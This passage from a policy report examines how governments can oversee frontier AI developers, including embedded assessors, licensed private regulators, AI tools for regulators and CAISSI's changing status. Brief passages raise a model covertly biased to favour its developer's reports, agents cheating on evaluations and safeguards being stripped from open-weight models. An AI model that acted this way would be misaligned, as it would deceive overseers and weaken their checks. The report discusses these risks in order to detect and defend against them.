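Money is less of a problem here than in most auditing. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire's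 role looks much like contract work, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Each developer picked its own assessors. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator has approved the company's people since 2020.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, saying the terms fall short of that. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any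 substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access.

These rules would probably have stopped an assessor from publishing something like the 2012 simulator result if she had heard of it only in conversation. But she could still have told readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. This right to describe an assessment's limits is the best feature of the agreements because it partly addresses the problem of omissions.

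### What the first assessment found

METR's first results from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. The work took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up.

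METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors. That may well be true, since facts that show how quickly a company is improving can also show a rival how to improve. Having to trust METR is better for readers than having to trust Anthropic, but they still can't check the reasoning behind much of the assessment.

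METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, the company that gave it access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to keep its access would probably have left that out.

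Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff and Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over it. METR had also disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would treat the closest such ties as conflicts of interest. METR's review weakens the charge of bias a little but does not affect the point about authority, since METR could say that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold but could not make Anthropic act.

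Governments get little from the agreements directly. The full Transluce report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement's terms don't list any public body as a recipient. If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal-only model, the public version must leave it out. The European Commission could try to demand the full report from OpenAI, though it is disputed whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, while the British and American testing bodies could only ask for it. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

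### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

A week later, the researchers published a letter denying misconduct. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He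 believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which information or policies were involved.

Nobody outside can judge between these accounts, because neither side has published the messages. The accounts are also partly compatible, since a researcher could sincerely think that an assessor needed a document and still break a rule by sending it. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the researchers' fear that the episode had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The firings could have this effect even if OpenAI was right about the facts, since other employees can't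 tell what is allowed either. OpenAI's November terms make this clearer by listing approved employees, but they let less information through.

A government could settle part of this by law, by defining what staff may tell a recognised assessor and forbidding retaliation against anyone who stays within that definition. A company could still dismiss an employee who passed its secrets to a competitor.

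### Proposals to license private overseers

Several proposals would turn such voluntary arrangements into a system. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some harm. It licenses private regulators that promise to achieve these outcomes, and requires every AI company to hire one. The private regulators choose their own methods and compete for customers. The government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

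Private regulators could pay high salaries and change their methods quickly, which government bodies struggle to do. But companies will prefer the least demanding regulator. To prevent this from weakening oversight, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that regulators will lose their licences if they are lax. The threat works if the government can see bad results, as it can with pollution or road deaths. If the bad result is a catastrophe that has never happened, a careless regulator will have the same record as a careful one until the catastrophe occurs.

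How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a model from evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators copy whichever strategies are doing well. They found that a bounty for catching unsafe companies can fail, because companies learn to be just safe enough that the regulators' existing methods don't catch them. Regulators then stop earning bounties, and nobody has a reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators steadily and taking the money away from any regulator that misses something it should have caught. But this requires somebody in government who knows what a good regulator should have caught.

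The American nonprofit Fathom has promoted a voluntary version of this idea, called independent verification organisations. A state licenses private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer gets some protection if people sue it over harm its model caused. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have created such a scheme, but it stalled. Developers would have a strong reason to take part, since a single large lawsuit could cost more than years of assessments, but they would also want the cheapest certificate that a court would accept. If the certifier had been careless, victims would still find it harder to win compensation.

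Britain wants to build an AI assurance industry before it decides on any licensing. The government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, plans a professional code of ethics, a skills framework, guidance on the information assessors need, and an £11 million fund for new methods. It treats registering individual professionals as a more realistic start than certifying whole AI systems, because the technical standards don't exist yet. An earlier government study counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance in Britain, but probably few of them have worked on an unreleased frontier model. While assurance is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report can also decline to buy it.

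### What happens when the inspected firm pays

Older industries provide good evidence on the incentive problem. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Thirty years later, both agencies gave their top grade to large numbers of mortgage securities that soon failed.

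Financial auditors have a similar conflict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress then set up a public board to inspect auditors' work and limited the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. They choose risky audits, so the figure overstates the general failure rate. Still, it suggests that private auditors get careless quite easily, even when they know their work may be inspected.

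Andersen's collapse in 2002 also shows a limit to the threat of withdrawing a licence. It left four large audit firms in the world, so regulators have since had good reason not to destroy another. They may be more reluctant still to withdraw a licence from an assessor of frontier AI models, because even fewer organisations can do that work today.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of a remedy, run with the state regulator and covering 473 plants. For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year,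 the auditors were also paid more for accurate reports. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence because it assigned plants to the new system at random. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, and in Gujarat a technician with the same instrument could check who was right.

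### What the government still has to do itself

Outside experts can add a lot of skill. METR learned things about Anthropic in eleven weeks that no official knew, and Transluce traced agents on Australian servers that the government had missed. In the Gujarat trial, private auditors did most of the measuring, but the trial worked because the regulator already had a numerical limit, assigned the auditors, and had a way to check them. A government that relies on outside experts to assess AI would need the same.

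The FAA can require that a catastrophic failure be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no such limit yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without a public standard, assessors test a company against its own promises. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. Experts can advise on where to set a threshold, but how much risk the public should bear is a political decision. Officials need to understand the technical choices well enough to make that decision, or the companies will make it for them, much as McCarty's model predicts.

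To choose the assessors, the government needs money and some knowledge of the field. The earlier rough estimate of $4.8 million a year for one area of risk comes to $800,000 for each of six developers, which any of them could easily pay into a common fund. The government could then assign teams to companies and rotate the teams, as in Gujarat. But an official who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one would have to choose by reputation or price, and the best-known candidates have the closest ties to the developers.

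Repeating a sample of the tests takes fewer people than doing all of them. If an assessor misreports a share *p* of its results, and officials repeat *n* results chosen at random, the chance that they hit at least one bad result is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share misreported | Tests repeated | Chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% |
| 10% | 22 | 90% |
| 5% | 22 | 68% |
| 5% | 45 | 90% |

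A small team could therefore keep a much larger industry fairly honest about the tests it reports. The team would need access to the same version of the model and the same "harness", the software that turns a model into an agent. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Officials would also have to allow for chance. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, about one in 35 tests of ten attempts each will show no successes, so a different result does not prove that the assessor lied. Repeating tests also can't reveal which other tests the assessor should have run.

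Finding those gaps takes somebody who can read a technical report critically. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, is careful but still easy to misread. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark, scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A minister might rush through an emergency law after hearing only that progress has doubled, or do nothing after hearing only the 1.1 figure. An adviser who knows the field would ask which explanation the redacted evidence supports, and would know whom to ask for it.

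The FAA had people who could have asked such a question about MCAS, but they thought the software could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees.

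## Using AI inside government

Officials who lack the time to read every safety report or repeat every test could give some of that work to AI models. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US government as a whole is adopting AI too slowly to deal with the problems AI will cause.

### The adoption gap

Vaintrob's first premise is that the government adopts AI more slowly than companies do. When she wrote, private-sector job adverts were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. The Defense Department held 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts by value or number, depending on the estimate, so civilian agencies were even further behind. She attributes this to old computer systems, disorganised data, slow purchasing and poor incentives, since an official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gains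 little if it works.

Her second premise is that the gap will widen. A company that uses AI well earns money and experience, which help it use the next model. Companies also get new models earlier, and agencies will probably find AI agents harder to adopt than chatbots. And if AI progress accelerates, an agency that stays a fixed time behind will fall further behind in what its tools can do.

A short calculation shows how this last point works. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every *D* months, and an agency's tools are *L* months out of date, a company's tools can handle tasks longer by a factor of

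2^(*L*/*D*)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if an agency's AI is a year behind a company's, the company's AI can complete tasks about 5.9 times as long (2^(12/4.7)). Suppose the company's AI can complete a 10-hour task and the agency's a 1.7-hour task. A year later, the company's can complete a 59-hour task and the agency's a 10-hour task. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from about 8 hours to 49. The difference is probably the better measure for oversight, because the developer can give AI every task between those two lengths, while officials still have to do them themselves.

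Vaintrob's third premise is that a government far behind in adopting AI cannot do its job. AI may cause problems that are more technical than usual and arrive faster, when officials are already busy. Agencies can't wait for a crisis before they start adopting AI, because they need time to buy tools, train staff and update sensitive systems. Democratic oversight could also suffer, because companies could turn profits from AI into political influence and an agency with no experts of its own could come to depend on its suppliers' advice. Within government, the bodies that adopt AI first could take over work from those that don't, even if nobody plans it.

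She accepts that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalls, if adoption becomes a national priority, or if the government takes more direct control of AI development. She also accepts that better tools can't make up for poor judgement or political deadlock. The Medicare case supports that caveat. Services Australia lost its first day and a half because nobody had checked an inbox.

### Her proposals and two fallback plans

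Vaintrob worries that after years of delay, a crisis will push agencies to install powerful AI systems in a hurry, with little testing. Rather than the fastest possible adoption, she prefers measures that make it both quicker and safer, such as simpler purchasing rules, better-organised data, more technical staff, and security approvals that agencies can reuse from one another. She thinks agencies should test AI before using it where mistakes are dangerous, and keep qualified people who can take over if it fails. She would start with the agencies that matter most for AI, including NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

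She also suggests preparing for failure. In her first scenario, which she calls state capacity collapse, the federal government is largely ineffective. Private auditors, institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and safety researchers working directly with developers would have to fill in. They would be a weak substitute, because none of them could compel an American developer to do much. In the second scenario, the government adopts AI late and in a rush. People outside government could prepare by testing tools in advance and organising teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice. Preparing for the second scenario looks more useful, because it requires few resources and also helps if the government adopts AI gradually.

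### What the measurements show

There is no longer much of a gap in ordinary use of AI. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports a Gallup survey of American workers from the last quarter of 2025.

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it several times a week or more | 21% | 25% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

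The gap in overall use has not widened recently either. The public-sector figure was 28% in the second quarter of 2024, and WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* gives 26% for the private sector early that year, so both rose by 15 points. But the comparison makes the government look better than it should, because a larger share of its jobs are office jobs. In finance, where most people also work at desks, 40% of employees used AI frequently. Asking a chatbot to draft an email a few times a year also has little to do with the deep changes that concern Vaintrob.

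Brookings studied how federal agencies use AI, drawing on the lists of uses they must publish, job adverts, official guidance and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total in both years. In 2025, large agencies reported 211 uses on average, midsize agencies 48 and small agencies 5. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not started.

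These counts are rough. Agencies report on themselves, some listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and clearer instructions explain part of the growth. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report. Still, the concentration is too large to be explained by reporting alone, and it matters for oversight because specialist regulators are often small agencies.

Brookings found that cautious managers, purchasing rules and public distrust slow adoption, along with the shortage of specialists. Budget planning starts a year and a half before the money becomes available, by which time the model an agency wanted may be obsolete. Security approval often covers a system as it stood on one date, so a major update can require a new assessment. An agency that wants to survey the public about a tool may wait six to nine months for permission. Worries about the security of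 AI agents are also holding back their adoption in government, according to a CAISI finding cited in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration.

Britain's official figures show similarly shallow use. In the *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which nearly 344,000 civil servants answered, 27% of staff in the typical organisation said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The figure was 57% at DSIT, AISI's parent department, and 22% at the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. Dunton's *People Survey 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 6.5% for the Scottish courts service. The differences between departments are too big to dismiss, even though people are poor judges of how much time they save. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service* describes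 a trade union survey in which nearly two in three civil service managers had used AI, nine in ten of them only for basic administration.

British companies are not far ahead of government. The Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Only a tenth of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively. An earlier survey in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of government bodies had deployed AI, though the comparison is imperfect because most businesses are much smaller than a government department.

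Vaintrob's first premise was probably true when she wrote, and it still holds for planning and for demanding uses of AI. The surveys give little support to her second premise, though they would miss a widening gap in how well people use AI. They also compare government with the average employer, whereas a regulator of frontier AI has to oversee the developers. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The gap between regulators and developers should worry a regulator most, and no survey of office workers measures it.

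### Work that AI can do for a regulator

Checking developers' disclosures against rules is a good candidate for AI assistance. An official first splits the rules into separate requirements, such as "describe how you tested for cyber misuse". A model then searches the developer's report for a passage that meets each requirement and marks the requirements for which it finds none. The official reviews the marked requirements and some of the others to catch the model's mistakes.

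Suppose six developers each file a report that must meet 100 requirements, and the reports fail to meet 30 of the 600. If the model finds 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, officials have about 56 cases to read instead of 600. At 15 minutes each, that takes 14 hours instead of 150. Officials would also miss three omissions, and a developer that knew how the model worked might be able to choose which three. The model also wouldn't find an omission that no rule mentions. For example, checking OpenAI's first email against a checklist for incident reports would not have shown Australian officials that it covered only one of the portals OpenAI's agents had entered.

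AI can also help with evaluations. AISI has already used a model to simulate the internet in its tests, and a model can search long records of an agent's actions for signs of cheating. A person still has to decide whether the test was good.

The best-documented use of AI by a regulator is fairly modest. SCL's *Ofcom's strategic approach to AI* reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, uses AI to translate foreign-language broadcasts that draw complaints. This cut its translation costs and freed staff for other work. Ofcom also built a tool that summarises responses to its public consultations. Ofcom's online safety work involves the kind of reading an AI regulator would do. Its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) analysed 104 records of how companies had assessed the risks to their users, and found notable problems with them.

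The figures for bigger savings are mostly forecasts. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, projects that AI could cut the time for a US nuclear licensing review by 65% and the labour by up to 77%. Dave also suggests savings of nearly 1% of US GDP if the method spread to all federal paperwork, which is a reason to read the slides as advocacy. The Department of Energy cites a study with a lower estimate, of up to 50%. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is moving in "small steps" because its chief data officer thinks going too fast would set it back.

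Companies that apply for licences may gain more from AI than the regulator does. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of an application in about a day. A team would normally take four to six weeks. That makes the tool 20 to 30 times as fast, while a review that took 65% less time would be only about three times as fast. The chapter was a first draft based on existing safety documents, and engineers would still have to do the underlying work. But if the difference is even partly real, a regulator that reads everything without AI will fall behind on paperwork alone. AI also makes it easier for a company to bury useful facts in a mass of other material, as Reiss feared.

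### Overseeing a developer with its own model

A regulator that uses OpenAI's model to check OpenAI's reports depends on the company to help assess information as well as supply it. A developer could train its model to rate the company's reports favorably, and officials would find this hard to detect. There is no evidence that any developer has done so. A more likely problem is that a model may not flag a report that leaves out a risk if the people who trained the model thought that risk unimportant.

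A company that supplies AI to a government also gains bargaining power over it. Vaintrob warns that heavy reliance on AI could weaken oversight of AI companies, especially if there are only a few of them. The European Commission would find it harder to order a model off the market if hospitals and tax offices across Europe depended on it.

A government that is a big customer can also influence developers, using its contracts to punish them for reasons that have little to do with safety. Brookings describes a public dispute involving surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had given a US company that label. Vaintrob suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, which would help with both problems.

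A regulator can reduce the risk that a model favors its own developer by checking each developer's reports with a competitor's model, though the competitor has its own reasons to want a harsh result. It is safer to use two models and read the cases where they disagree. Officials could also test a model for this bias by running sample reports with 50 known omissions through it twice, once under its own developer's name and once under a competitor's. If the model missed 15 omissions in the first run and 5 in the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test requires someone who can create realistic omissions, so it works only for a regulator that already has some expertise.

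Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a developer will not want its unreleased test results to pass through a competitor's computers. The regulator can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and running it on its own machines. The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but checking a report against a checklist doesn't usually require the best model.

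### Officials who stop practising

Officials learn to spot weak safety reports by reading many reports. If a model reads them first, new staff may never develop that skill, and after a few years nobody will be able to tell when the model is wrong. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that those staff would also learn less from anything new they read.

This objection is plausible, though most current use is too shallow to test it. Staff lose few skills when a model takes the minutes of a meeting. The National Audit Office's *The NAOs AI Strategy* (2026) makes human oversight and "ownership of judgement" principles for the auditors' own use of AI. Such principles need a working practice. A regulator could have staff read a random fifth of the reports before they see the model's findings, which would keep them in practice and measure how often the model makes mistakes. This would take up some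 of the time the model saves, and busy managers will be tempted to drop it.

Officials can also learn about AI by using it. Vaintrob recommends low-risk experiments to build expertise among existing staff. Someone who has caught a model inventing a quotation will probably read a developer's claims about accuracy more carefully, though a regulator would still need people to test models.

### Checks on the government itself

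Better tools make a government more powerful, which citizens may have reason to fear. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) focuses on the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. Leaders who want to abuse these institutions have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse or deliberately work slowly. Several military commanders refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, for example. An AI system that follows any instruction would remove that check and make it cheap to watch a whole population.

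Outsiders would find it hard to notice such abuse. Much of the work is secret, and contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data on how the government uses their models. American rules already require agencies to publish some information about AI that affects people's rights or safety, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing the risks.

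The rules have also become narrower. In 2024 they covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced a decision, but in 2025 they covered only AI that was the principal basis for one. Of the more than 1,000 uses that Brookings could match across the two years, agencies had moved 32 out of the stricter category. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 included a tool that helps the FBI decide which threats to look at first. An official who makes the final decision may still depend heavily on such a tool.

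Forethought wants agencies to keep full logs of their AI use as official records, with automatic warnings to a court or congressional committee when a system behaves suspiciously. It also proposes letting national security whistleblowers take their concerns to Congress and giving Congress's auditors more capacity to examine these systems. Another proposal is to train government AI to obey the law even when an official instructs it otherwise, though someone would have to decide which laws it should apply and how. Some of this oversight could be easier with AI than with human staff, because models leave records that other models can search.

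This objection is much stronger against AI in policing than against a tool for reading safety reports, but it also counts against part of Vaintrob's case. She expects adoption to help democratic oversight keep up, which depends on who adopts AI. If ministries and the police get the best models while parliaments and courts do not, the people meant to check the government will fall behind it. Forethought therefore wants legislatures and courts to adopt AI as well, and accepts that some of its safeguards would slow adoption elsewhere.

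### Fallbacks for countries without frontier developers

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction two weeks later, and Fable was available abroad again on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses what other countries can realistically do about this.

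Training a competing model is out of reach for nearly all governments. The cost of a single training run for a leading model has been growing about 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, and on that trend it will exceed $1 billion by 2027. Even the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, depends on American chips and accepted American conditions to get them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures and give rough costs.

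| Fallback | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers under national control that can run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of national data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| An open-weight model adapted to a national language or a priority field | Under $10 million for each model |
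| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The last item in the table would cost roughly as much as AISI's budget, which is about $86 million. A small country could share the cost with its neighbours. It is probably the best purchase in the table for a regulator, because the other three items are of little use without people who can tell whether a model works.

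Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, which in practice means the United States and China, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. A regulator that holds American developers' secrets could hardly send them to a Chinese company's service, but it could run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how capable such a reserve can be. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. That is good enough for much routine defence and almost certainly for reading documents, but not for showing a government what the most dangerous models can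 do.

Keeping an open-weight model in reserve has costs and risks. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so a government that stores the model without suitable computers has no working fallback. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its origin may raise security questions. In July there were reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to keep lawful copies on their own machines and practise switching to them.

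Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. After their paper appeared, the White House asked in September for new models to be kept from AISI, which supports their argument, although this was a request and did not rely on a licence. The June withdrawal could still be an exception, since most users had Fable back within three weeks and American companies want foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Britain lost access in June like everyone else, despite having considerable computing power and one of the best testing bodies in the world. The United States follows some of the same advice at home. A presidential memorandum in June told its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep operational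 control of the systems that run them.

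## Turning findings into decisions

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Its supervisors at the US Federal Reserve had known about serious weaknesses for more than a year. They had legal powers, trained examiners and access to the bank's books, and hardly any government has all three for frontier AI.

### What the supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

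The bank's assets tripled from the end of 2019 to the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they heard bad news. Soon after the bank failed, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress what his staff had done.

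| Date | Supervisors' action |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Lowered its rating for management |
| October 2022 | Told senior managers they were worried about interest rates |
| November 2022 | Issued a formal finding about interest rates |
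| Mid-February 2023 | Briefed the Federal Reserve's board, naming the bank as a particular concern |

When the bank failed it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. It listed the failures of the bank's board and managers first among the causes of the collapse. But it also found that supervisors had not fully recognized how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they identified. Examiners had noticed the bank's exposure to interest rates in three yearly examinations before they made a formal finding. They planned to lower its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank failed first. They also spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its risk management,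 and never finished it.

The delay was partly cultural. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching conclusions, although no written policy required this. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the conclusions about this change of attitude the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous". The rules had also changed. In 2019 the Federal Reserve exempted all but the biggest banks from its strictest scrutiny, as KQED reported.

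Barr had a reason to favor that explanation, because his predecessor had made the 2019 changes. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. The review partly concedes the point. According to a passage in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements might not have saved the bank, though they would probably have made it more resilient. But rising interest rates don't explain why supervisors who had seen the danger took more than seven months to write an agreement about it.

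Most of this delay came after somebody had found the problem, so more examiners would have shortened it only a little. An AI regulator could reduce such delays by making action the default. For example, it could restrict a model 30 days after a serious finding unless a named official decided otherwise in writing. An official would then have to defend any decision not to act. Faulty tests would sometimes lead the regulator to restrict safe models, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

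### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI can't order a developer to do anything, so its findings matter only if someone with more power reads and believes them. Its position in the US government became much less settled during 2026. A new director lost the job within days of being appointed in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. Since then the head of its parent institute, NIST, has also been CAISSI's acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

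In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time the centre lost its first director of the year, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage it. Cairncross's office also made the September request that kept new models from AISI.

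An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November describes a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relies on two unnamed former officials. It agrees with the other account on the direction of the change but not on how far it had gone.

Critics of the arrangement worry that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Nobody has published an example, but CAISSI no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would probably not notice one. The end of publication is therefore probably a bigger problem than the new reporting line. A centre that published its results could report to the White House with much less risk, because journalists and other laboratories could compare them with officials' accounts.

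Others argue that being closer to the president would give CAISI more influence and perhaps a budget above its current $10 million a year, though the extra money is still only a hope. The Silicon Valley Bank case supports the argument about influence, since supervisors' warnings spent months moving through their organisation. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

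An elected leader, or someone answerable to one, should decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But whoever decides should not control the reported test results. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became President Trump's AI czar in October. His job is to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership in AI, which gives him a reason to prefer reassuring results, much as Japan's industry ministry had a reason to keep the country's reactors running. CAISSI's testers could protect their work by signing and dating each finding before any political official saw it. The White House could still overrule the testers, but it would have to explain why to a congressional committee that had received the original findings.

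### A science body, a regulator or a security agency

Developers can be fairly open with a science body such as CAISI or AISI because it cannot punish them. Researchers also like working there because they can focus on research and sometimes publish it. But developers can ignore its findings. A regulator with legal powers can require developers to act on its findings, but companies are more likely to bring lawyers to meetings and dispute each conclusion. Security agencies already have secure computers, cleared staff and specialists in cryptography and cyberattacks, but they publish little and have other responsibilities.

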